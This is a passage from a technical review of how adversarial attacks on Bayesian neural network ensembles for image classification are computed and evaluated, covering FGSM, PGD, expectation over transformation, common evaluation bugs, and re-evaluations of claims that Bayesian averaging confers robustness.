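| SGLD | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 10.7% |
| SGHMC | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 10.6% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 10,000 | 180 | 180 | 10.4% |
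| Cyclical SGHMC, preconditioned | 10,000 | 180 | 180 | 12.5% |
| HMC | about 20 million | 240 | 240 | 10.4% |

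## How a white-box attack on an ensemble is computed

FGSM and PGD need the gradient of a loss with respect to the input image. For one network, a single backward pass computes it. An ensemble has many networks, so the evaluator must decide which to use at each step and how to combine their gradients. A poor choice weakens the attack and makes the ensemble look more robust than it is.

### What the attacker holds

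The strongest attacker has the exact networks that will make the prediction. A sampled ensemble is normally a fixed set of saved networks, so its predictive average is a deterministic function that the attacker can differentiate exactly. The attacker doesn't need to fit the whole ensemble in memory. Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, loaded one SGLD network at a time and added up the gradients. They pointed out that an attacker with the training data needs to store only a starting network and a random seed, because rerunning SGLD regenerates the rest. Computing time is a bigger problem, because 40 steps of PGD against an ensemble of 900 networks, as in the HMC benchmark, take 36,000 forward and backward passes per image.

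Another attacker can draw networks from the same distribution but doesn't know which ones will make the prediction. This is the usual situation with VI, which draws new weights for each prediction. It would also arise with SG-MCMC if the user averaged a random subset of the saved networks, or kept the chain running and replaced old samples with new ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, still count an attack as white-box when the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the values drawn.

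The weakest of these attackers has access to only one network and relies on the altered image also fooling the ensemble. This can work well. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one of their twelve maxout networks, the ensemble's error rate was only about three percentage points lower than when they attacked all twelve. But if such an attack fails, the ensemble may still be vulnerable, because the attack was computed on a single network instead of the ensemble.

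### Expectation over transformation

The standard method for attacking random predictors, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from work on physical objects. A camera may see an object from any angle, so an altered surface has to fool the classifier across many views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) maximized the expected log-probability of a chosen wrong class over random views, drawing new views at every gradient step. The classifier labelled the paper's 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

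A random draw of network weights can take the place of the random view. If f(x, θ) is the output of a network with weights θ, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(x,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\nabla_x f(x,\theta)] \approx \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(x,\theta_i),$$

with k fresh draws at each step.

The draws have to be fresh because an attack on a small fixed set can overfit to it. Xie and colleagues (2018) proposed a defence that resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Their strongest attack used a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, and it reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues optimized over the whole distribution of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at the same ε for another defence, which switched off neurons at random.

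Overfitting is a concern if the attacker saves time by using the same 10 networks out of 900 throughout the attack. It is not a concern when the attack uses every member of a saved ensemble, because those same members make the prediction.

### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

Let p_i be the probability that member i gives to the correct class. An attacker could try to increase either of two losses:

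$$L_A = -\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{i} p_i\Big), \qquad L_B = \frac1S\sum_{i}\big(-\log p_i\big)$$

L_A is the loss of the averaged prediction, which is what the ensemble actually outputs. L_B is the average of the members' own losses. Since ∇p_i = p_i ∇log p_i, their gradients are

$$\nabla L_A = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla(-\log p_i), \qquad \nabla L_B = \sum_i \frac{1}{S}\,\nabla(-\log p_i).$$

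L_A gives more weight to members that still favour the correct class, while L_B weights all members equally. But a member's loss gradient is itself larger when the member is wrong, which increases that member's influence on the attack. With two classes, let z_i be the logit, log(p_i/(1 − p_i)). Then ∇(−log p_i) = −(1 − p_i)∇z_i, and the factor 1 − p_i grows as p_i falls. The table shows the result for two members that disagree.

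| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on loss gradient, L_A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on loss gradient, L_B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on logit gradient, L_A | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Weight on logit gradient, L_B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An attack on L_B puts nine-tenths of its weight on member 2, which already misclassifies the input. Reducing member 2's probability for the correct class to zero would lower the ensemble average by only 0.05, while reducing member 1's to zero would lower it by 0.45.

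The two attacks can move a pixel in opposite directions. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers member 1's logit at a rate of 2 and raises member 2's at a rate of 1. The derivative of L_A is 0.09, so the first attack brightens the pixel. The derivative of L_B is −0.35, so the second attack darkens it, which raises the average probability of the correct class.

L_B can also be high when the attack fails. If three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001, L_B is 4.68, but their average is 0.6 and the prediction is still right. If all three give it 0.4, L_B is only 0.92, yet the prediction is wrong. Because −log is convex, L_B is never smaller than L_A, so a high L_B does not guarantee a high L_A. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the loss of the average.

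The choice matters little when the members agree. If both members give the correct class 0.9, the two gradients are identical. The gradients differ more as the members disagree more, and disagreement is the reason for using a sampled ensemble. *TREND* (2020) reports that one member's gradient tends to dominate the average in ensembles generally, especially when the attack is weak, and calls this "gradient domination". *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) reports a similar effect in attacks on sets of object detectors, where members with large losses influence the attack more than members with small losses.

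Vadera and colleagues attacked their SGLD ensembles with the gradient of L_B. They wrote that this gradient follows directly from the formula for the predictive average, but for log loss it does not, so their finding of excellent robustness is based on the weaker attack. The correct gradient needs no more memory, because the attacker can still load one network at a time and add up ∇p_i instead of ∇log p_i. Dividing by the sum of the p_i changes only the gradient's length, which FGSM and PGD do not use.

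Attacks described as EOT can use different losses. The turtle attack averaged log-probabilities, which suited its purpose because each photograph gets its own prediction and nobody averages them. It also targeted a particular wrong class, which reverses the imbalance between members. If the attacker raises the average log-probability of the wrong class in the two-member example, member 1 gets a weight of 0.45 and member 2 gets 0.05, so the attack works mostly on the member that is still right. A targeted attack is therefore a useful second test for an ensemble that has withstood an untargeted one.

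The attack depends on how the ensemble combines its members' predictions. A majority vote has no gradient, so the usual approach is to attack the sum of the members' logits instead, as *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes. If the system answers with one randomly chosen network, an attack that fools the average may still fail on many individual networks. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) explains that a sum of losses has an advantage in this case if each loss falls to zero once its network is wrong, because the remaining networks then determine the direction of the attack.

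### How many networks to draw at each step

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ADV-BNN*, trained a variational network on adversarial examples. They tested it using PGD with one new draw of the weights per step, expecting the noise to cancel over many steps. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy, and they concluded that an attacker would gain little from extra effort.

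Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, instead averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. The results are for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They are compared with those of an ordinary network also trained on adversarial examples, both as Liu and colleagues reported it and after Zimmermann retuned its training.

| Budget ε | Adv-BNN, one draw | Adv-BNN, several draws | Ordinary network, as reported | Ordinary network, retuned |
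|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 37.6% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 30.6% |
| 0.07 | 21.1% | 8.6% | 7.0% | 10.8% |

Most of Adv-BNN's apparent advantage under attack came from drawing too few networks when computing the attack. At ε = 0.035, its lead of 10.2 points became a deficit of 0.3. The better attack accounts for 7.3 points of that change and the retuned baseline for 3.2. At ε = 0.07, they account for 12.5 and 3.8 points. The retuned baseline is less accurate than Adv-BNN on clean images, at 53.9% against 59.9%.

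A simple model explains why more steps did not help. Suppose a pixel's gradient varies across networks, with a mean 0.3 standard deviations above zero. If the variation is Gaussian, one draw gives the right sign 62% of the time, and the average of ten draws does so 83% of the time. PGD moves the pixel a full step whether the sign is right or wrong, so with steps a quarter the size of the budget, the pixel wanders back and forth. In the long run, its average position is just over 60% of the way from its original value to the best limit for the attack with one draw per step, and over 90% with ten. More steps only prolong the wandering, while smaller steps or more draws per step would reduce it.

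With only one draw, L_A and L_B also give the same step, because taking the sign discards the weights. Each network drawn then moves the pixel by the same amount, no matter how little that network could change the averaged prediction.

Zimmermann averaged gradients of the loss, as in L_B, and did not report the number of draws per step, so the true robust accuracy could be lower than 30.3%. Feng and colleagues attacked the loss of the average prediction, using 10 draws per attack step and 100 for the prediction itself. They saw no need for more draws in the attack because it already succeeded. If an attack fails, the evaluator should keep increasing the number of draws until robust accuracy stops falling.

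### Errors that made Bayesian networks look robust

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind four papers that claimed robustness or attack detection for Bayesian neural networks. All of it applied softmax twice. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, and standard attack packages include it in their loss because they expect logits. A Bayesian network has to apply softmax before averaging, so it outputs probabilities, which the package then treats as logits. With ten classes, a probability of 1 for the correct class becomes e/(e + 9), or 23%, and a probability of 0 becomes at least 8.5%. The loss can therefore vary only between 1.46 and 2.46.

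Feng and colleagues say that this flattening weakens the attack. It should matter more for attacks that use the size of the gradient than for FGSM and PGD, which use only its sign. The size of the effect cannot be determined from the corrected results, because each evaluation contained at least one other error. The flattening is easy to detect because, on an image that the ensemble classifies with near certainty, the attack's loss starts near 1.46 instead of near 0. Passing the logarithm of the averaged probabilities to the package solves the problem, because softmax turns it back into the same probabilities.

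Numerical saturation can stop an attack. The networks in the code of Carbone and colleagues (2020) and Bortolussi and colleagues (2022) produced very large logits. If the correct class leads by 110 logits, every other class has a probability of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, because the smallest positive number it can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged, and the evaluator counts this as a success for the defence.

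An evaluator can detect this failure by recording the share of zero gradients at each step. Feng and colleagues corrected it by dividing the logits by 100 during the attack, which would reduce a lead of 110 to 1.1. They then tested the altered images on the original networks. Rescaling changes how much each member contributes to the average, so the attack is computed on an approximation of the ensemble. This is legitimate because only errors by the original ensemble count. With this and the other errors fixed, PGD cut the robust accuracy of HMC on MNIST from a reported 97% to about 2%.

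Smith and Gal (2018) tried to detect attacks on a classifier of cats and dogs, but their code left batch normalization in training mode, which rescales each image's values using the mean and variance of the current batch. The code processed clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches, so a detector could separate the groups by their batch statistics instead of by anything in a single image. An evaluator can check for this by holding the weights fixed and classifying the same image alone and in several different batches, which should not change the output. Any randomness that belongs to the prediction rule, such as dropout (switching off neurons at random), has to stay on during the actual evaluation.

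The code of Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that designed cSGLD, computed the attack's gradient on one randomly selected network, although the prediction averaged several. An image altered to fool one network may not fool the others, and the averaged prediction then stays correct. Using more networks to compute the gradient at each step again tests for this problem.

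The same code set PGD's step size to at least 10,000, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Every step therefore moved each pixel with a non-zero gradient to an edge of the budget, and later steps could not refine the result. Feng and colleagues reduced the step to a tenth of the budget. At ε = 0.16 on MNIST, their corrections lowered accuracy under PGD from 11% to 4%.

### Larger budgets and AutoAttack as checks

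*Gradient masking* is the general name for a model whose gradients are of little use to an attacker although the model remains vulnerable. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
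- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the budget still fail on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

Each sign contradicts something that must hold for a well-run attack. For instance, every image within a small budget is also within a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a deterministic classifier must then give them all the same label. With ten equally common classes, measured accuracy above 10% at that budget means the attack failed. Feng and colleagues recommend this kind of test whenever a Bayesian network seems robust. If the network still resists, they suggest attacking a single network, or several fixed ones, drawn from the posterior.

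A defence can pass all five checks and still depend on masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested one such defence, which adds learned random noise to a network's weights. They compared networks with and without the noise, both trained on adversarial examples. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise (EOT), accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues therefore recommend adding EOT to the list, but caution that even this may miss some cases.

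*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, so an evaluator cannot weaken them by choosing badly. The third looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth, Square, is a random search that needs only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The evaluator must still pass AutoAttack the ensemble's averaged prediction in the right form, or softmax will be applied twice.

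*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that a combination of 17 attacks lowered robust accuracy on leading CIFAR-10 defences by at most 0.99 points more than AutoAttack did. So AutoAttack is hard to improve on for those models, though this may not hold for random predictors. Feng and colleagues did not run AutoAttack because PGD alone had already broken every Bayesian network they tested.

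## The claim that Bayesian averaging cancels attack gradients

Two of the four papers with faulty code also gave a theoretical reason to expect robustness. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argued that under certain conditions the gradients that FGSM and PGD follow average to zero over the posterior. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof. If the result held for real networks, a Bayesian network would resist gradient attacks without special training.

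### Why the gradients should cancel

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Most points in that space look like static, and images of digits occupy a tiny part of it. Carbone and colleagues assume that real inputs lie on a smooth surface, the *data manifold*, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The loss gradient at any image on the surface has a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it.

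The part of the gradient along the surface vanishes if the data are unlimited and the network is very wide. Earlier convergence results show that training then drives the loss to zero at every point of the surface. A loss that is zero everywhere on the surface has no slope along it, so any remaining gradient points off the surface. Networks that agree perfectly on real images can still differ there, because there are no data off the surface.

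To deal with the off-surface part, take any fully trained network and let v be its off-surface gradient at an image x. Carbone and colleagues show that some other setting of the weights gives the same outputs all over the surface but has gradient −v at x. They construct it by adding a small bump to the first network's function. The bump is zero on the surface and reverses the slope at x, and a wide enough network can reproduce the sum. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under a flat prior they are equally probable, and their gradients cancel in the average:

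$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for almost every } x \text{ on the surface}$$

A single network drawn from the posterior can still have a steep gradient. The formula averages the members' loss gradients, as L_B does. In this limit every member gives the correct class the same probability, so L_A has the same gradient as L_B.

This argument is incomplete because cancellation requires opposite gradients to be equally common, and the construction shows only that both exist. For example, a quantity that is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 averages 0.8. Bortolussi and colleagues describe the cancellation claimed in 2020 as a conjecture and prove it for a narrower case where the surface is a flat subspace, the weights have independent Gaussian priors and the network is infinitely wide.

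An infinitely wide network of this kind is equivalent to a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After training on inputs x₁, …, x_N, the mean of the function is a weighted sum of kernels:

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

Suppose the kernel depends only on the dot product, so that K(x, x_i) = g(x·x_i), and let v now be a direction perpendicular to the subspace. The slope of m along v is the sum of a_i g′(x·x_i)(v·x_i). Every v·x_i is zero because the training inputs lie in the subspace, so the slope is zero for a dataset of any size. Removing the gradient along the surface still requires unlimited data.

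For a fully connected network, a symmetry argument gives the same result without infinite width. The first layer depends on the input x only through products w·x. Each first-layer weight vector w is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal parts do not affect any training output, so their posterior equals their prior, a Gaussian centred on zero. Reversing the sign of all the orthogonal parts leaves the posterior unchanged but reverses every off-surface gradient, so these gradients average to zero.

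### A linear illustration

A model with a single linear score shows how much this cancellation could protect a finite ensemble. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let the score be w·x, with positive values favouring the correct class. Suppose that 700 inputs are always zero in the training data, so each of their weights keeps its Gaussian prior, with standard deviation 0.1. The attacker may move every input up or down by ε = 0.1.

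The best attack moves each input against the sign of its averaged weight. With S independent samples, the averaged weight has a standard deviation of 0.1/√S, and its average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times that. The expected shift in the score is therefore

$$0.1 \times 700 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt S}\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \;\approx\; \frac{5.6}{\sqrt S}.$$

| Independent samples | Shift in the averaged score |
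|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |

If the clean score is 1, the attack changes the label for one network or an average of 10, but not for an average of 100. The averaged gradient never reaches exactly zero, and FGSM uses only its sign, so the attack always uses the full perturbation budget but has less effect on the averaged score.

Correlated samples help less because their errors are similar. If 1,000 saved networks have an effective sample size of 10, averaging them leaves a shift of 1.8. Off-surface weights also mix slowly, since only the prior acts on them. A prior with standard deviation 0.1 gives U a curvature of 100 in those directions. At α = 2 × 10⁻⁶, SGLD needs about 10,000 steps for one effective sample, or 100 epochs with 50,000 images in batches of 500. A 200-epoch run would therefore yield about two independent values of these weights, no matter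 how many networks the user saved.

The same cancellation can happen without a posterior. In the linear model, the data have no effect on the 700 weights, so independently trained networks without weight decay keep their random starting values, which also average toward zero. Weight decay protects even a single network because it eventually shrinks the unused weights to zero. Carbone and colleagues think other ensembles probably share the zero-average property. But they expect the bootstrap, which trains each network on a different resampling of the data, to fail because the resulting networks differ along the surface instead of off it.

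### The assumptions on real data

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the mechanism on data from a known surface, the line x₁ = x₂ in a plane. They trained networks with one hidden layer, using HMC or SGD, and measured the average slope of the prediction at right angles to the line. With HMC and a noise setting of 0.1, this slope fell from 0.113 with 16 hidden units to 0.048 with 512. With SGD, it fell from 0.434 to 0.123. The slope along the line stayed between 1.3 and 1.6. So averaging reduces off-surface gradients when the data lie on a flat surface, although widening the network also reduced them with SGD.

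Sensor noise and small variations keep images from lying exactly on any surface. The data therefore weakly constrain the off-surface weights and can push them in the same direction in every network. Averaging does not remove this shared component. In the linear illustration, if each of the 700 weights had a shared component of size 0.02, the attack could always shift the score by at least 1.4, even with infinitely many samples.

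Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiment suggests that the shared part is large. In the linear illustration, an attack computed on one of 12 independent networks would shift their average by about 0.47, compared with 1.6 for an attack computed on all 12. In the experiment, an attack computed on one member worked almost as well against the ensemble of 12 maxout networks as an attack computed on all of them. Both attacks may have been strong enough at ε = 0.25 to hide some difference, but such similar results would be hard to explain if the networks' weaknesses were independent.

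A real surface is probably also curved, so a direction that leads off the surface at one image may run along it at another. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect the gradients to cancel approximately, because for many choices of kernel only nearby training points affect a prediction, and a small piece of a curved surface is nearly flat.

The zero-loss requirement is even further from practice. Carbone and colleagues' most accurate HMC networks reached about 95% on MNIST and 89% on FashionMNIST, so some slope along the surface must remain. Their proof also needs a flat prior. They expect a wide Gaussian to make little difference, but an informative prior could favour one of two opposite gradients. They concede that no rigorous test shows how close a given network is to the limit.

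### A zero gradient does not rule out nearby adversarial inputs

The theorem concerns the slope of the average loss at a point on the surface, but an adversarial input can lie anywhere within the budget. For example, suppose a hidden unit outputs max(0, a), with a = −1 for the clean image in every sampled network. Moving off the surface changes a by a different amount in each network. If these changes are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the unit's average output is 0 at τ = 0, about 0.08 at τ = 1 and 0.40 at τ = 2. The average output rises in either direction even though its slope at the clean image is zero, and enough such units could change the label.

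Standard PGD can exploit this because it usually starts from a random point within the budget. That point is normally off the surface, and the theorem does not guarantee that the gradient vanishes there. Carbone and colleagues' conclusion that any gradient-based attack must fail in the limit is therefore too strong.

An attack that does not use gradients can search the neighbourhood directly. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared PGD with three alternatives:

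- Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO) estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the averaged prediction.
- A surrogate attack trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian one, then runs PGD on the imitation.
- A genetic algorithm starts with random changes within the budget. It repeatedly keeps those that raise the loss most, combines them and alters some at random.

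They used ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. On MNIST, the HMC networks had a robust accuracy of about 95% under PGD. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective than PGD against these networks, and up to 30% more effective on FashionMNIST. The surrogate attack also did much better than PGD on MNIST, even though it didn't query the Bayesian network while searching for the altered image. ZOO estimates the same gradient that PGD uses, and it did about as well as PGD, as one would expect if the averaged loss is flat around the clean image.

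These HMC networks therefore had adversarial inputs that PGD missed. A black-box attack beat a white-box one, and a search without gradients found adversarial inputs that a gradient-based attack did not, which are two of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of gradient attacks, because Yuan and colleagues ran PGD for only five steps. They also note that the HMC networks remained much more robust than networks trained with SGD usually are, even against the genetic algorithm.

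Gradient attacks worked well against networks sampled from cruder approximations to the posterior. On MNIST, PGD reduced accuracy to about 10% for networks sampled with SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited by SGD. On FashionMNIST, PGD was the most effective attack against every method except HMC. This pattern fits the theorem, but numerical saturation in the HMC networks could also have produced it.

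Bortolussi and colleagues also reported that Bayesian networks resisted gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks did. The only such attack they tested was ZOO, which they chose because it had worked against networks with masked gradients. Yuan and colleagues, including Wicker and Laurenti from the Bortolussi paper, had already found that ZOO was no better than PGD against HMC networks and that the genetic algorithm was much stronger.

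### The original HMC and VI experiments

In 2020, Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images from each dataset at ε = 0.1, computing each gradient from 250 posterior samples. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. The table gives the share of images still classified correctly.

| Dataset and method | Random change | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
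| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random changes did more damage than PGD in three of the four cases. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that the gradients had vanished. The same result is also evidence that the attacks had failed, because the random changes alone put the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST at no more than 85.0%. PGD was also weaker than one-step FGSM in three of the four cases, which is another of the warning signs.

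*Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Däubener, Frank et al., 2020) pointed out that attackers had already broken Bayesian neural networks by computing gradients from several posterior samples.

Carbone and colleagues also plotted the averaged gradient against the number of samples, and it shrank to near zero by about 100 samples. In the linear illustration, the gradient would be ten times smaller at that point even if the cancellation went no further, so the plots do not show that the attack is harmless.

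In a larger experiment with more than 1,000 networks, the more accurate HMC networks were also more robust to FGSM, but this trend did not appear for VI. Carbone and colleagues used a different ε for each training method, so readers cannot use the plots to compare HMC with SGD. Saturation could also explain the trend within HMC, if the more accurate networks had larger logits.

The extended paper gives lower figures, measured on a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and gradients from 50 samples, at ε = 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST.

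| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| VI | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

At the same budget on MNIST, VI's accuracy under PGD is now 50.8% instead of 93.8%. HMC is still much more accurate than SGD under attack, but it is seven percentage points less accurate on clean images. The attack still uses L_B, the weaker of the two losses.

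### The 2024 re-evaluation

Feng and colleagues corrected the attack code and ran it on MNIST networks trained with the original code.

| Method | Attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| VI | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| VI | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from a stronger attack rather than from the corrections. The original figures are for ε = 0.1 and 15 steps of PGD, while Feng and colleagues used 40 steps and give ε = 0.3 in their description of the re-evaluation. Tripling the budget would lower accuracy even if neither evaluation had bugs. The re-evaluation shows that these networks are not robust at the usual MNIST budget, but it does not give a corrected figure for ε = 0.1.

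Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked the loss of the averaged prediction. They tested HMC, VI with independent Gaussians, Monte Carlo dropout (which keeps dropout on at prediction time), and function-space VI (which optimizes a distribution over the network's outputs). The table shows robust accuracy for a four-layer convolutional network on the first two datasets and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

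| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3: FGSM | MNIST: PGD | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.1: FGSM | FashionMNIST: PGD | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: FGSM | CIFAR-10: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44% | 0.57% | 32.79% | 6.73% | – | – |
| VI, independent Gaussians | 2.60% | 0.64% | 13.95% | 5.50% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space VI | 41.94% | 0.60% | 23.93% | 5.45% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.19% | 0.52% | 18.45% | 5.37% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
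| Ordinary network | 37.18% | 1.10% | 34.73% | 8.02% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

PGD reduced every network's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing. The ordinary network did slightly better than all the Bayesian ones on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ranked in the middle on CIFAR-10. Testing with FGSM alone would have made function-space VI look far more robust than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out HMC because running it on a ResNet-18 would take a supercomputer.

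At budgets this large, almost any undefended network fails, so a modest advantage could go unnoticed. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests at smaller budgets while varying the training settings. Robust accuracy varied widely with the settings and random seeds, and they found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. They credit the first negative result to a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas, which compared HMC with an ordinary network on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the gap between HMC and SGD in the extended paper, 86.4% against 33.4% at ε = 0.1.

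The HMC evidence also has weaknesses, including an inconsistency in the reported accuracy. Feng and colleagues describe a chain trained on 10,000 MNIST images, with 100 samples discarded and 100 kept, that reached about 96% accuracy, but their results list the HMC network at 99.26% on clean images.

The chain they describe was also short. Each sample took 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001, a trajectory of length 0.02. For a weight with unit mass, constrained only by a prior with standard deviation 0.1, a trajectory must be about 0.157 long to produce an independent sample. At 0.02, successive samples have a correlation of 0.98, so 100 of them carry about as much information as one independent draw, and the off-surface gradients would have had almost no chance to cancel.

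The original experiments had a similar limitation. Carbone and colleagues used 10 steps of size 0.005 for their attack results, and under the same assumptions 250 consecutive samples would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones. Neither group's HMC results come close to the infinite average in the theorem.

Too few independent samples cannot explain why VI failed, because VI draws each network independently. Feng and colleagues averaged 100 networks for each prediction, and PGD still reduced accuracy on MNIST to 0.64%. The Gaussian that VI fits may be narrower than the true posterior, which would make the networks more alike and their gradients less likely to cancel. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that the networks share most of their weaknesses.

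Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments. They say the theoretical analysis is correct in the infinite limit but doubt that it explains anything observed in finite networks.

Carbone, Bortolussi and their co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. Three of them have also worked on certification, which computes a guarantee for every input within a budget, so the result does not depend on how good an attack is. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Wicker, Patane and colleagues, defines one form of robustness for the network's probabilistic behaviour and another for its decisions. Feng and colleagues note that certified guarantees in general hold only for budgets much smaller than those in standard attack tests.

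## What happened when SG-MCMC ensembles were attacked

Feng and colleagues left SG-MCMC out of their 2024 re-evaluation, so the evidence on sampled ensembles comes from older and smaller tests. Palacci and Hess found no robustness in 2018, while Vadera and colleagues reported excellent robustness in 2020. In *An Adaptive Empirical Bayesian Method for Sparse Deep Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that SGHMC was more robust to strong attacks than ordinary training. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Gallego Alcalá (2021) compared several methods related to SGLD.

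| Year | Sampler | Network and data | Attack | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SGLD and two preconditioned versions | Two convolutional layers and a dense layer; MNIST | FGSM | Not stated |
| 2019 | SGHMC, with a fixed or an adaptive prior | Two convolutional and two dense layers; MNIST, FashionMNIST | FGSM | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 2020 | SGLD | Small convolutional networks; MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 40-step PGD | 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST, 0.005 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 |
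| 2021 | SGLD and two versions with interacting chains | Three dense layers of 1,000 units; MNIST | FGSM, computed on a separate network | Several strengths |

Only the 2020 test included PGD, and none of the four used AutoAttack.

### Near-zero accuracy after ten epochs of SGLD

Palacci and Hess trained their network for ten epochs with each method and then altered the MNIST test images with FGSM.

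| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 96.0% | 2.9% |
| SGD, fixed learning rate | 96.5% | 2.0% |
| SGLD | 97.2% | 1.8% |
| SGLD, diagonal preconditioner | 97.1% | 1.9% |
| SGLD, Kronecker-factored preconditioner | 97.0% | 2.0% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so the attack worked. Most errors in robustness tests make a model look too robust, and none of these models looks robust. But the ordinary network also lost almost all its accuracy, so the test could not have revealed a modest advantage for SGLD.

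Palacci and Hess do not state the ε they used. FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced the accuracy of the single MNIST network that Feng and colleagues tested to 37%, so Palacci and Hess either used a larger ε or had more fragile networks. Their networks' clean accuracies of 96% to 97% are low for convolutional networks on MNIST, which suggests that ten epochs did not fully train them.

Palacci and Hess also do not state how many networks they averaged, or whether they computed the gradient from the whole ensemble or from one member. These omissions matter less than they would if the ensemble had resisted the attack, because if images computed on one member fooled the average, a proper attack on the average should do at least as well. They describe the outcome as a failure to detect attacks, but they report only accuracy for the attacked images, not uncertainty.

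The ensembles may also have had little variety, which is a bigger problem. Networks saved within a run of about 1,200 steps probably made nearly the same predictions, and averaging near-copies protects no better than using one of them. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an ensemble from a long run would perform under attack.

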